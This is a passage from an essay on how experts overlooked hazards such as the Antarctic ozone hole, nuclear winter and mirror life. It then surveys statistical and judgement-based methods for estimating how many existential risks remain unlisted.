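Another explanation for the late discovery is a popular story about NASA's Nimbus-7 satellite, which had been mapping ozone since 1978. In the story, the satellite's software threw out the low readings as errors, and NASA found the hole in its own data only after the British had published. *The Loss of '84 and the Surprise of '85*, a teaching text from the Lawrence Hall of Science, still tells pupils that scientists had instructed the computer to ignore readings outside the expected range.

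The statistician Friedrich Pukelsheim had heard the story as a warning against statistical methods that suppress outliers, and he tried to find out whether it was true. Colleagues knew the story, but none could supply any facts. In April 1990 Richard McPeters, head of NASA's ozone processing team, answered with a letter, which Pukelsheim (1990) printed in *Robustness of Statistical Gossip and the Antarctic Ozone Hole*. McPeters traced the story to a colleague's wrong answer on a television programme. The software flagged values below 180 Dobson units as doubtful but kept them, and in July 1984 the team noticed a sudden rise in flags for October 1983.

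The team suspected the instrument and looked for a ground station to compare it with. The South Pole station had reported a normal 300 units, but that figure was wrong because the operators had used the wrong wavelengths. The Halley Bay readings were correct, but the station did not send them to the shared archive. Bhartia and McPeters (2018), in *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole*, write that good South Pole data arrived in October 1984 and confirmed the satellite readings. In December the team submitted an abstract for a conference the following August, and the British paper came out in between.

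An earlier chance came in October 1983, when Shanklin wrote to ask NASA whether satellites could confirm values of around 200 units. The letter went to Wallops Island, which handled balloons and rockets, and there is no record that anyone forwarded it to the satellite team at Goddard. Forwarding it would not have helped much at the time, because Goddard was about nine months behind and had not yet processed that spring's data.

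Farman remembered NASA's part less kindly. In a British Library interview, which a reader quotes beneath Gavin Schmidt's *What did NASA know?* (2017), he said that the software had flagged about 70% of one October's data and that nobody was looking. His disagreement matters because NASA's version comes from the people whom the story embarrasses. But Farman also said that NASA had not deleted the data and that it knew about the low values by about January 1985, so the story that NASA threw the data away is false. Expectations did slow NASA down. Bhartia and McPeters explain that the program calculated ozone using 21 standard profiles, ranging from 200 to 650 units, and could not reliably process anything far outside that range.

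Schmidt blames poor communication between isolated groups. That seems right, and it changes the lesson, because the automatic alarm worked and people responded to it. Their check failed because the only comparison data they had were faulty, while another organisation held good data. Japanese scientists had also recorded low ozone at their Syowa station in 1982. When Shigeru Chubachi presented the results at a conference in 1984, the audience advised Chubachi to go home and check the calibration, according to another of Schmidt's readers.

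### Nuclear winter

People began to study the effects of nuclear weapons in 1945. Weapons scientists and military planners concentrated on blast and radiation, and took fallout much more seriously after the Castle Bravo test of 1954. In the 1970s atmospheric scientists added damage to the ozone layer. Fires received far less attention, although Hamburg, Tokyo and Hiroshima had all burned within living memory. Planners left out fire damage to the target, and almost nobody considered how the smoke would affect the climate.

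Lynn Eden, a research scholar at Stanford University, explains the first omission in *Whole World on Fire*. In Eden's account, organisations frame the problems they try to solve and then build knowledge that fits the frame. The US Air Force believed in precision bombing, which aims to knock out particular installations, so it wanted to know how much blast a particular structure could withstand. It became very good at predicting this but developed no comparable knowledge of fire, and experts outside the military reinforced the imbalance. As the blast predictions improved, planners presumably had more reason to rely on them.

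The error was probably large. Eden writes that a nuclear firestorm "would extend two to five times farther than blast damage", as quoted in Stanford University's *Lynn Eden's book offers hot lessons from Cold War*. If the damage is roughly circular, the fire would cover four to 25 times the area. The article concludes that the government underestimated what its weapons would do and built far more warheads than its plans required.

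A reviewer in *Physics Today* criticized Eden's account, writing that newcomers to a field sometimes "discover" what specialists have known for years and then suspect a conspiracy to hide it. The charge of conspiracy seems misplaced, because Eden's explanation relies on routine and doesn't require anyone to have concealed anything. But if specialists did know about fire, the government failed to use knowledge it already had, which is a different problem from second-order ignorance.

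The omission of smoke from studies of nuclear war's effects on the climate is a better example. In 1982 Paul Crutzen, who had earlier shown how nitrogen oxides destroy ozone, and John Birks published a study of the atmosphere after a nuclear war. They concluded that smoke from burning forests and cities could block much of the sunlight over a large part of the Northern Hemisphere. In 1983 Turco, Toon, Ackerman, Pollack and Sagan (TTAPS) followed this up using models they had developed for volcanic eruptions. They calculated that temperatures on land could fall well below freezing, an effect that became known as nuclear winter.

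The idea that smoke from cities burned in a nuclear war could cool the climate came 37 years after Hiroshima. It required the expertise of people who studied small particles in the atmosphere for quite different reasons. Large eruptions were already known to cool the climate, and anybody who combined that fact with photographs of burning cities had the beginnings of the idea. Particles had also been missing from the apparently unrelated study of ozone loss, and some of the same specialists helped to solve that problem. Rowland's references on polar clouds include a 1986 paper by Toon, Turco and colleagues and another from the same year by Crutzen and Arnold.

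Researchers still disagree about how severe a nuclear winter would be. In 2021 the US Congress ordered a study of the atmospheric effects of nuclear war, which the National Academies published in 2025 as *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War*. The committee examined in turn which weapons explode where, how much there is to burn, how the fires behave, how high the smoke rises and where it goes. It found major uncertainties and data gaps at every stage, and recommended that US agencies support projects to compare models. Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects* reports that at the launch the National Academies asked for less attention to extreme cases and more to the range of possible outcomes.

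Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, describes scientists as divided. Alan Robock and Brian Toon, a member of the TTAPS group, are among the more alarmed. Their book *Earth in Flames* (2025) compares nuclear winter with the aftermath of the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs. Everyone in this debate now takes smoke into account, which earlier assessments did not, and they argue about how much there would be.

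The 2025 report deliberately leaves out fallout, because Congress asked the committee only about other effects. Early researchers had studied fallout without considering smoke, whereas readers of the 2025 report at least know which hazard it omits.

### Mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a pair of gloves. In nature, DNA is always right-handed and the amino acids that make up proteins are left-handed. Mirror life would be built entirely from the reversed forms. None exists, but some synthetic biologists, who design and build biological systems, had spent years working towards a mirror cell.

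One of them, Kate Adamala, had assumed that the immune system would find some way to detect any invading molecule, and she did not know how much detection depends on a molecule's handedness. Immunologists could have told her. But they and their colleagues in ecology and biosafety had not thought about the danger either, because they regarded mirror cells as science fiction and did not know, as the synthetic biologists did, that such a cell might be feasible.

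Informal conversations during 2023 and 2024 brought the two together. In December 2024, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues published *Confronting risks of mirror life* in *Science*, along with a technical report of about 300 pages. The 38 authors came from immunology, ecology, evolutionary biology, planetary science, biosecurity, policy and synthetic biology, according to Stanford University (2024), where four of them worked. They warned of untreatable infections and irreversible damage to ecosystems, and argued against building mirror organisms at all. Two of them later wrote in Think Global Health that somebody could build mirror bacteria within 10 to 30 years.

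Once the right people were talking, this gap closed in about two years, although the synthetic biologists had been at work for longer. As with CFCs, what made mirror life attractive was also a clue to its danger. Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, mentions that mirror-image molecules could lead to more effective medicines. One reason is that the body's enzymes, which fit molecules of the ordinary handedness, are slow to break down the mirror versions. Anyone who knew this and was planning a whole mirror cell had good reason to ask what else in the body would fail to deal with it.

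*Alerte à la biologie miroir*, in the magazine of the French national research centre, reports that the international scientific community has taken up the subject of mirror life. *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026) describes how some scientists are pushing for a ban or at least heavy restrictions. Ireland quotes the synthetic biologist John Glass as saying that pretty much everyone agrees that creating mirror life is a bad idea, but Glass is one of the warning's 38 authors, so his opinion isn't independent. Ireland adds that prevention is proving harder than one might expect, because researchers want to keep the useful work on mirror molecules and must decide where to set the limit.

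Policy on mirror life is at an early stage. In November 2026 the research organisation RAND published Glickstein's *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (2026) for officials who might be new to the idea. It explains what mirror life is, how it differs from other biological risks and what the emerging policy discussions cover, and it repeats the estimate of 10 to 30 years. In the same month, *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (Nield, 2026) reported that scientists may now be able to detect mirror life.

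The evidence of danger is less direct for mirror life than for the ozone hole. Farman's group and the expeditions measured the ozone loss and its cause, but nobody has observed a mirror bacterium infecting anything, and nobody could without first creating the danger. The case rests on what immunologists know about ordinary microbes. That is good evidence, and waiting for better would be reckless, but it supports the slightly weaker conclusion that bringing in more disciplines revealed a *plausible* catastrophe that the builders had missed.

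### Arguing from dangers that somebody found

People can cite these three cases only because somebody eventually noticed each danger. Hazards that nobody has noticed can't serve as examples, and they may be quite unlike the ones that can. The average delay across known cases will also tend to be too short, because it includes only omissions that have ended, such as the twelve years for cloud chemistry and the 37 for smoke. If nuclear planners in 1945 also overlooked something that nobody has noticed since, that omission has lasted 81 years and isn't counted.

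The cases also leave out failed searches. Committees often invite people from other disciplines and learn nothing important, and historians seldom write about those meetings. Without records of them, nobody can say how often adding a discipline reveals a danger, or which disciplines are most likely to do so. Still, the ozone hole alone shows that specialists on a hazard can't be relied on to know which variables matter, and Currie's argument that it is unclear which disciplines will matter requires little more than this.

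Selection also makes the kind of ignorance look different from what it was. Here are six of the omissions and the people who already had some of the missing knowledge.

| What was left out | Who knew something about it | Why it stayed out |
|---|---|---|
| CFCs as a source of chlorine | Lovelock, and separately Stolarski and Cicerone | Nobody had combined the facts |
| Reactions on cloud particles | Molina and Rowland, who had named the gap | Nobody knew how much they mattered |
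| The cycle in which two ClO molecules combine | Nobody | Chemists had yet to recognise it |
| Fire damage to targets | Fire specialists | Planners did not use the knowledge |
| Smoke and the climate | People who modelled volcanic eruptions | Few had connected it with war |
| Immunity to mirror cells | Immunologists | They thought mirror cells were science fiction |

Only the ClO cycle required a discovery that nobody had any part of. In most of the other cases, the ignorance was what Torres calls person-relative, since one community lacked knowledge that another already had. Omissions that can be fixed by talking to another community are discovered sooner than those that require new science, so they will dominate any collection of examples, whatever their share of the total. The pattern is therefore only weak evidence that investigators could find most of what they are missing by talking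 to the right people.

Luck may also have made past dangers look milder than they were. In a lecture that CERN recorded under the title *Nobel Prize in Chemistry 1995*, Crutzen argued that mankind had been "very lucky" over ozone and that things could have been far worse if manufacturers had happened to base their products on bromine instead of chlorine. Atom for atom, bromine destroys more ozone because, as Solomon explains, relatively little of it gets tied up in reservoir gases. With bromine-based products, severe losses might have arrived in the 1970s, before anybody understood the chemistry. Scientists had time to discover their mistake largely because manufacturers chose chlorine for commercial reasons unrelated to ozone.

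Hindsight can also make a missing discipline look more obvious than it was. Farman said of the ozone hole that "when you look back with hindsight it is perfectly obvious" that Antarctica was the place to look, and admitted to being as guilty as anyone. But it was not obvious to him at the time, even though he had been collecting the measurements for years. Molina and Rowland's 1974 paper discusses whether CFCs might dissolve in the ocean or be removed by living things. If somebody had asked them then which other experts they needed, an oceanographer and a microbiologist would have seemed sensible choices, and a specialist in polar clouds an odd one.

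The early signs need the same scepticism. The Noxon cliff looks important now because it turned out to have the same cause as the ozone hole. In 1985 it was one of several unexplained observations of the stratosphere, and most such puzzles do not turn out to involve a disaster. Likewise, a sudden rise in strange satellite readings usually means a faulty sensor, and the people who told Chubachi to check the calibration were giving generally good advice, even if it looks conservative in retrospect. Judging whether a sign was useful would require counting how often similar signs led nowhere, and nobody seems to have done this for the ozone case.

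One can avoid some of this hindsight by relying on what people wrote before they knew the outcome. Molina and Rowland's remark about particles and Shanklin's 1983 letter both qualify. In each case, somebody had identified a gap or seen an anomaly and had asked for help in good time, but lacked an answer. An investigator who collected the stated limitations of atmospheric models in 1980 would have listed cloud particles, though probably alongside many items that proved unimportant.

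Finding the right discipline isn't always enough. Nuclear planners received predictions of fire damage, and Eden recounts that these nearly became part of war planning in the early 1990s. The planners still left fire damage out, even though it was a known variable by then.

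## Estimating how much has been missed

Past omissions are a reason to expect gaps in today's list of hazards, but they don't show how large the gaps are. Investigators can try to estimate their size from the overlaps between experts' lists, from how long humanity has survived, from how often scientific arguments turn out to be wrong, or by asking people for a number. These estimates are hard to compare because they measure different things.

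### Counting hazards nobody has named

Ecologists face a similar problem when they estimate how many species live in a forest after seeing only some of them. The number of species they have seen exactly once is a useful clue. If almost every butterfly they catch belongs to a species they have already caught several times, there are probably few species left to find.

The statistician I. J. Good published a formula based on this clue in 1953, developing an idea of Alan Turing's. Suppose a panel mentions hazards 120 times in total, counting repeats, and 30 hazards are mentioned only once. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next mention will be of a new hazard is 30/120, or 25%. If one of the 120 mentions were picked at random and treated as the last, it would be new only if its hazard appeared nowhere among the other 119, which is true of 30 of the 120. The next mention should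 be about as likely to be new.

This 25% is a share of future mentions and gives little indication of how many hazards are missing. There could be a hundred that experts mention occasionally or thousands that they hardly ever mention. The statistician Anne Chao later showed how to estimate the minimum number missing by also counting the hazards that came up exactly twice. If there were 15 of those, the minimum would be about 30² / (2 × 15) = 30.

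Capture-recapture estimates a total more directly. Biologists catch some fish in a lake, mark them, put them back and later see what share of a second catch is marked. For hazards, two panels replace the two catches. Suppose one panel lists 40 hazards and another lists 30, with 20 in common. The second panel found half of the first panel's hazards, so its 30 are presumably half of all hazards, which makes the total 60 (40 × 30 / 20). The panels named 50 different hazards between them, so about 10 are on neither list.

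This reasoning assumes that the panels work independently and that all hazards are equally easy to think of. Suppose there are 100 hazards, of which 30 are obvious and 70 are obscure. Each panel names 90% of the obvious ones and 10% of the obscure ones. Each list has about 34 hazards, and about 25 appear on both. The formula gives a total of 46. Since the panels have named 43 between them, only three hazards seem to be missing, when 57 are.

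Good–Turing has the same weakness. It estimates the chance that the next mention will be new, and a hazard that no expert of this kind would ever name doesn't affect that chance. Before 2023, for example, synthetic biologists and immunologists would probably have left out mirror life, and nothing in their lists would have revealed the omission.

Choosing panels from very different disciplines reduces shared blind spots, but it can make the estimate too high. If military strategists and microbiologists each list mainly the hazards of their own field, the overlap might be only five, and the formula would give 240 hazards. The estimates also depend on what counts as one hazard. Someone who lists engineered influenza and engineered smallpox separately will find more hazards mentioned only once than someone who counts both as engineered pandemics.

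Neither method measures how dangerous the missing hazards are, and a list that lacks only nuclear war may be much worse than one that lacks fifty other hazards. Still, a high estimate of missing hazards from similar panels is good evidence that their list is incomplete, because shared blind spots would have lowered the estimate. A low estimate is much weaker evidence that the list is nearly complete.

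### Surviving for 200,000 years

Our ancestors had to survive every natural hazard, including any that nobody has listed, so humanity's survival provides evidence about all of them. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) use this evidence in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* to set an upper limit on the total natural risk.

Suppose that the chance of extinction is the same small number μ every year. The chance of surviving *t* years is then (1 − μ)^*t*, which is very close to *e*^(−μ*t*). *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If μ were high, surviving that long would have been extremely unlikely, so we can rule out high values.

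How high the extinction rate μ could be depends on how lucky we are willing to believe we have been. If the chance of surviving 200,000 years, *e*^(−μ × 200,000), was one in ten, then μ = 2.3 / 200,000, or about 1 in 87,000 a year. If the chance was one in a million, μ is about 1 in 14,000 a year. Over a century, the risk of extinction at these rates is roughly 1 in 870 and 1 in 140. The genus *Homo* has lasted about two million years, and using that record lowers the 1 in 87,000 to 1 in 870,000.

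The limit of 1 in 87,000 a year means that humanity would have had a 10% chance of lasting this long if the risk were that high. The probability that the true risk is lower also depends on what one believed beforehand, so it isn't necessarily 90%.

Torres's objection about observation selection applies here, because only a species that has survived can study its own record. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues test how much this matters. In their models, early humans must take a further step, such as developing language or science, before they can study their record. If that step has the same chance of happening every year, the limits hardly change. Even if it would normally take billions of years, the limit of 1 in 87,000 becomes only about 1 in 53,000, and the limit of 1 in 14,000 becomes 1 in 12,000.

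Suppose that species like ours typically die out after a thousand years, and that science typically takes a million years to develop. A few species will still develop it, but nearly all of them will do so unusually early, because those that take longer die out first. They will therefore look back on a record of only about a thousand years, while ours is 200 times as long.

This reply fails if every species takes the same amount of time to develop science. If that always took exactly 195,000 years, any species that could date its own fossils would find that it had survived at least that long, however dangerous its world. Only the last 5,000 years would count as evidence, and the limit of 1 in 87,000 would weaken to about 1 in 2,200.

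Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find such a fixed timetable implausible. At an extinction risk of 1 in 10,000 a year, humanity would have had only about a 1 in 500 million chance of lasting 200,000 years. They argue that anyone who can believe humanity survived against those odds should also accept that science might have arrived early by chance. They add that art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago but became widespread in Europe and western Asia only about 45,000 years ago, so the timing of such steps can vary widely. The archaeological evidence is less convincing than the argument about chance, because early art doesn't show that science could have come early too.

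They also find that the limits are consistent with evidence that observation selection should affect less. Fossil estimates of mammal extinction rates go up to 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, the typical human-like species lasted about 620,000 years, and there have been 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years.

The limits don't apply to risks from new technologies, because our ancestors didn't face those risks. Nuclear weapons have existed for 81 years, and the same calculation with *t* = 81 shows only that the yearly risk of extinction from them is probably below 1 in 35. For a technology invented tomorrow, *t* is zero, so the record doesn't rule out any level of risk. *When Communication Enables Catastrophe* estimates that a civilisation with nuclear weapons on high alert faces a yearly risk of between about 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. Even at 1 in 100, it would have a 44% chance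 of surviving 81 years, so humanity's survival since 1945 is not very reassuring.

Technology can also make old hazards worse. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025) cites the risk researcher Seth Baum's warning that the survival estimate ignores how natural threats might interact with the fragile systems of modern civilisation. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues accept that this can happen, since aircraft can spread a natural disease and someone could mistake a small asteroid impact for a nuclear attack. But they point out that, given humanity's record of survival, anyone who puts the yearly chance of extinction from a natural disease above 1 in 1,000 must believe that modern conditions have made natural disease at least 14 times as dangerous, and perhaps 870 times.

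Humanity's survival record also provides no evidence about existential catastrophes short of extinction, such as permanent collapse or permanent dictatorship, because early humans had no advanced civilisation to lose.

### Allowing for a flawed argument

A missing variable is especially serious when a calculation has made the hazard look negligible. If physicists calculate that an experiment has a one-in-a-billion chance of destroying the Earth, the figure holds only if their argument is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, express this as a formula. Let *X* be the catastrophe, let *A* mean that the argument is sound, and read the vertical bar as "given that":

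*P*(*X*) = *P*(*X* | *A*) *P*(*A*) + *P*(*X* | ¬*A*) *P*(¬*A*)

The physicists have calculated only *P*(*X* | *A*). Suppose their argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and the chance of catastrophe if it is flawed is also one in a thousand. The possibility of a flaw then contributes 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁶ to the overall risk, while the calculated risk contributes only about 10⁻⁹. The overall risk is therefore just over one in a million, a thousand times the physicists' figure. Repeating their calculation to more decimal places would make no difference.

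An argument can fail because of its theory, its model or its arithmetic, so Ord and colleagues break down *P*(*A*), the probability that the argument is sound, into the chances that each of the three is good enough. Arithmetic failed in 1999, when a Mars spacecraft was lost because one team's software used imperial units and the other team expected metric ones. Lord Kelvin's estimate of the age of the Earth is closer to second-order ignorance. He calculated that the planet had been cooling for 20 to 40 million years, but nobody yet knew that radioactive decay heats it from within. The formula can allow for such an omission before anyone has thought of it.

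### How often arguments fail

Ord and colleagues estimate the chance that a paper is flawed partly from retractions. Journals had withdrawn about 6 in 100,000 papers in a large biomedical database. According to a statistical model, the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Ord and colleagues treat this range as a minimum because many flawed papers are never withdrawn, though they note that errors may be less common in the hard sciences.

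A general error rate, however, overstates how often an argument fails in a way that matters, because many errors are harmless. For example, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues give the odds of the 200,000-year fluke as 1 in 200 million, although their own formula gives about 1 in 485 million. They also write that eruptions occurring every 17,000 years exceed their limit of 1 in 14,000 a year, when such eruptions are slightly rarer than the limit. Neither error affects their conclusions.

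Nuclear reactors provide a more relevant test. *Quantification of Unknown Unknowns in Astronomy and Physics* (Hatfield, 2022) cites work on claims that reactors should fail about once in a million years of operation. The world's reactors had already had accidents after about 15,000 years of combined operation, when the chance of even one would have been about 1.5% if the claims were right. Reactors tend to fail for reasons that nobody had anticipated.

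The formula can be applied to an existential risk from particle colliders. Before a collider opened at Brookhaven in New York, some people feared that it might create "strange matter", which could conceivably convert the whole planet into strange matter too. One safety analysis put the risk below 2 in a billion for each year of operation. Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in the argument. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the calculated risk.

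The argument relied partly on the fact that natural collisions in space have not destroyed the Earth, which overlooked observation selection. The collider had been running for five years before Tegmark and Bostrom pointed this out in 2005. Another team's analysis gave a limit of 1 in 5,000 under its most cautious assumptions, then changed it to 1 in 50,000 after Kent identified problems, as *The Black Hole Case* (2009) describes. These episodes show that published safety arguments about the end of the world can contain mistakes. But Tegmark and Bostrom's corrected limit, less than one in a trillion a year, was also lower than the original one, so finding a flaw in a safety argument doesn't mean that the danger was greater than people thought.

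That is why the formula also includes *P*(*X* | ¬*A*), the chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed. This term is the formula's weakest point, because nobody has a good way of estimating it. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) contrasts a physicist's remark that the risk from the Large Hadron Collider was below 10⁻⁴⁰ with a chance of 1 in 10 or 1 in 100 that the safety assessment was wrong. The comparison is a good reason to ignore the 10⁻⁴⁰ figure, but 1 in 100 would be the risk of disaster only if a mistake in the assessment made disaster certain.

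Ord and colleagues start from the level of risk society might accept. If it would accept an expected loss of 1,000 lives from running the collider, then with 6.5 billion people alive at the time, the risk of disaster would have to be below about 1.5 in 10 million. If the chance of a flaw was 1 in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought it too bold to assume this without a further argument. A sceptic could reply that 0.15% is already high for a disaster with no established mechanism. When an argument for safety fails, we are left with the probability of disaster we had reason to assign without it, which for some feared disasters may be very small.

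Ord and colleagues argue that when the calculated risk is almost zero, a flaw in the calculation is more likely to mean that the true risk is higher than that it is lower, because practically any other value is higher. They add that even if there is a 90% chance that their own argument is wrong, the remaining 10% raises a published risk of one in a billion to about one in ten million.

The best remedy is a second argument that doesn't depend on the first. A 2008 study argued that any black holes made at the Large Hadron Collider should decay almost at once. If they did not, they should keep an electric charge, and natural ones like them would already have stopped inside the Earth without doing harm. If that was also wrong, any black holes able to destroy the Earth quickly would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. A mistake about how black holes decay would not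 affect the evidence from the stars.

### Castle Bravo

Ord and colleagues' most dramatic example of a flawed model is Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test at Bikini on 1 March 1954. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*, the designers predicted a yield of 6 to 7 megatons, but the bomb produced 15. Fallout spread over 7,000 square miles and irradiated islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died.

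The usual explanation is that the designers had not properly allowed for what happens when a fast neutron hits lithium-7, one of the two forms of lithium in their fuel. The collision releases tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily, and this supposedly added a great deal of energy that nobody had counted. Ord and colleagues write that lithium-7 contributed most of the explosion's energy.

This explanation is probably wrong, although it would have been a perfect example of a missing variable. Bates and Chadwick (2024) call it false in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*. They work at Los Alamos, where the bomb was designed, and confirm that its scientists knew little about the reaction beforehand. A paper published on the day of the test put the rate of one part of the reaction at about a seventh of the modern value for tritium production. But when Los Alamos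 simulated the bomb with its modern computer codes, lithium-7 contributed little to the yield. A colleague at Livermore, the other main American weapons laboratory, got similar results with that laboratory's own codes. Bates and Chadwick suspect some other weakness in the original calculations, perhaps in how they described the behaviour of materials under extreme conditions. They think the real reason may never be fully understood.

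Castle Bravo still shows that experts can be wrong by a factor of two in an experiment they know has high stakes. It is also a warning about learning from past omissions. After the test, people looked for something the designers hadn't known, found a real gap and assumed it explained the failure. For decades, hardly anybody seems to have checked whether filling that gap would have corrected the forecast.

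### Estimating hidden errors from disagreement

Retraction rates give only a crude estimate of the chance that a particular argument is wrong. Hatfield instead tries to estimate the chance of hidden error in a subject by comparing different ways of measuring the same thing. If several independent measurements disagree by more than their stated uncertainties allow, at least one must contain an unidentified error. The size of the disagreement gives some idea of how large such errors are.

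Hatfield compares two ways of doing this. William Press's 1996 method treats each measurement as either good or worthless, and estimates the share of good ones along with the quantity of interest. Bernal and Peacock's 2018 method assumes that every measurement contains some information, but that it may be off by an unknown amount and its error margin may be too large or too small.

One of Hatfield's cases concerns how often colliding particles of light turn into matter. Three kinds of evidence disagree. Combining them in the ordinary way gives a rate about 7% below the one that standard physics predicts, with a margin of error narrow enough to suggest that the theory is wrong. Allowing for hidden errors with either method makes the results consistent with the theory. Across Hatfield's three cases, this allowance roughly doubled the main margin of error and raised the probabilities of extreme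 values by many orders of magnitude. The two methods usually agreed on those probabilities to within about a factor of ten.

Hatfield's more sobering example, from nuclear fusion, is the laser energy needed to reach ignition, when a fuel pellet gives out more energy than the laser put in. Hatfield started from an illustrative estimate of 10 megajoules, similar to real estimates at the time, and calculated ranges that should contain the true value nine times out of ten.

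| Method | Energy needed for ignition (megajoules) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary calculation | 9 to 12 |
| Press | 7 to 33 |
| Bernal and Peacock | 4 to 73 |

In December 2022 the National Ignition Facility in California reached ignition with about 2 megajoules, which was outside even the widest range. One miss doesn't discredit a method that should fail one time in ten, and the 10-megajoule figure was only an example. But Hatfield's calculation assumed that the answer lay between 2 and 100 megajoules, and most earlier surprises in the field had pushed estimates upwards. The methods can widen a range, but they rely on assumptions of their own.

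These methods also cannot detect an error that affects every measurement, or a possibility that lies outside the question. Hatfield gives the example of measuring clumps of dark matter when there is a small chance that dark matter doesn't exist. The methods are therefore better suited to a poorly measured variable than to an unknown hazard.

### Asking people about "something else"

The most direct approach is to ask somebody for the probability of the catch-all, the entry for everything not on the list. Experiments suggest that the answers will be too low. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein tested this in *Fault Trees* (1978, reprinted 2012) with diagrams of the reasons a car might not start. The full diagram had six named branches (the battery, the starting system, the ignition, the fuel system, other engine problems and vandalism) and a seventh for all other problems. Some participants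 estimated how many of every 100 failures belonged to each branch, and others did the same with a diagram that lacked three of the named branches.

Students who saw the full diagram put about 8 of every 100 failures in the catch-all and 39 under the starting system, ignition and vandalism combined. People whose diagram lacked those three branches should therefore have put about 47 in the catch-all, but they put 14 there and assigned most of the rest to the branches they could still see. Experienced mechanics did better, but they still put only about half as many failures in the catch-all as they should have. People also gave a branch a larger total share when it was split in two. A long, finely divided list of known hazards may therefore make the unknown ones seem less important, even if nobody has learned anything new.

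Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations for this underestimate: people may fail to think of the missing causes, they may be unsure whether a cause belongs in the catch-all or under a visible branch, or they may trust that whoever drew the diagram included everything important. An investigator could counter the first problem by asking people to think of a few missing causes before they answer. That would be easy with cars, but it can't work for hazards nobody has imagined.

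The experiments are limited as evidence because Fischhoff and colleagues used the answers of other participants who saw the full diagram as their benchmark, rather than repair records, and because a car has a finite number of parts. It seems reasonable to expect the same tendency with existential risk, but the size of the error with cars doesn't justify multiplying somebody's estimate by three.

### Estimates of unforeseen existential risk

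Very few people have estimated the existential risk from dangers that haven't been identified. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at 1 in 30 from unforeseen human-made dangers and, separately, 1 in 50 from "other" human-made risks. Michael Dickens, in *The Importance of Unknown Existential Risks*, compares these figures with an estimate by Pamlin and Armstrong (2015), who put the chance of catastrophe from "unknown consequences" at 0.1% over a century. Ord's figure for unforeseen risks is about 33 times as high.

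The two sources agree more closely on how unforeseen risks compare with known ones. Ord ranked unforeseen risks equal to engineered pandemics and below only artificial intelligence. Pamlin and Armstrong considered them at least ten times as likely to cause a catastrophe as any other risk they estimated, except possibly artificial intelligence.

Dickens argues that unknown risks may be more important than most people assume, but offers no number and is at most 50% confident in the argument. The natural risks humanity has always faced look fairly low, twentieth-century ones such as nuclear war look higher, and those that depend on future technology look highest. If the pattern continues, some of the greatest risks remain undiscovered. Ord likewise observes that scientists in 1930 would have missed most of the risks in *The Precipice*.

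The pattern could also be partly an illusion. People can lower their estimate of a hazard after surviving it for a long time, as they have with asteroids, but they haven't had that chance with a new one. Recent hazards may therefore look worse because we know less about them. One reader of Dickens's essay added that some of the mechanisms behind early fears about nuclear weapons turned out not to warrant concern. Both explanations could be true, and the history of human-made risks is too short to separate them.

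Another argument for a lower figure is that people may get better at preventing catastrophes before the most dangerous technologies arrive. Dickens reports that this was Ord's main reason for not going above 1 in 30. Dickens also considered whether a complete classification could show that there were no unknown risks left, but gave up after about a dozen categories, which were too vague to show what might cause each catastrophe or how likely it was.

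Ord presented the estimates in *The Precipice* as showing "the right order of magnitude", and ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks it reasonable to see some guesswork in them. This is most true of the estimate for unforeseen risks, where there is no mechanism to examine and no record of accidents. When somebody identifies such a hazard, its share of the probability moves from this catch-all category to the list of named risks. But the discovery also suggests that there is more to find, so it isn't obvious whether the catch-all estimate should shrink.

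### Comparing the estimates

| Method | What it estimates | What it can't capture |
|---|---|---|
| Good–Turing | The chance that the next mention names a new hazard | Hazards that such experts would never name |
| Capture-recapture | How many hazards such panels could name | Shared blind spots, and how dangerous the missing hazards are |
| Survival record | The highest plausible yearly risk of extinction from long-standing natural hazards, listed or not | New technologies, and catastrophes short of extinction |
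| Flawed-argument formula | The risk from one known hazard, allowing for mistakes | Hazards that nobody has analysed |
| Hatfield's comparison | The plausible range of one quantity, allowing for hidden errors | Errors common to every measurement |
| Direct judgement | How strongly somebody believes that an unlisted hazard will cause a catastrophe | Whether that belief is accurate |

Decision-makers most need to know the chance that something missing from the list will cause an existential catastrophe. Only direct judgement addresses this question, and it has the least evidence behind it. The survival record can narrow the estimate a little. If all natural hazards together have less than a 1 in 870 chance of causing extinction in a century, undiscovered natural hazards can account for only a small part of an extinction risk as high as 1 in 30. Most of such a risk would have to come from what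 people build or do, or from how they have changed the conditions in which natural hazards occur.

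## Searching for unlisted hazards and variables

Even if most undiscovered extinction risk comes from what people build or do, investigators have an enormous area to search. They can work backwards from the outcomes they want to avoid, consider how things they already know about might combine, or ask other people what they have missed. It makes sense to ask them last, because it takes up their time and the earlier work helps investigators decide what to ask.

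### Working backwards from an outcome

Investigators can search for hazards by starting with the outcomes they want to avoid, rather than with possible causes, as is usual. Joseph Guillaume, who models water resources, describes this technique in *Blackboxing unknown unknowns through vulnerability analysis*. The investigator looks for conditions that could lead to those outcomes, then tries to prevent the conditions or adapt to them.

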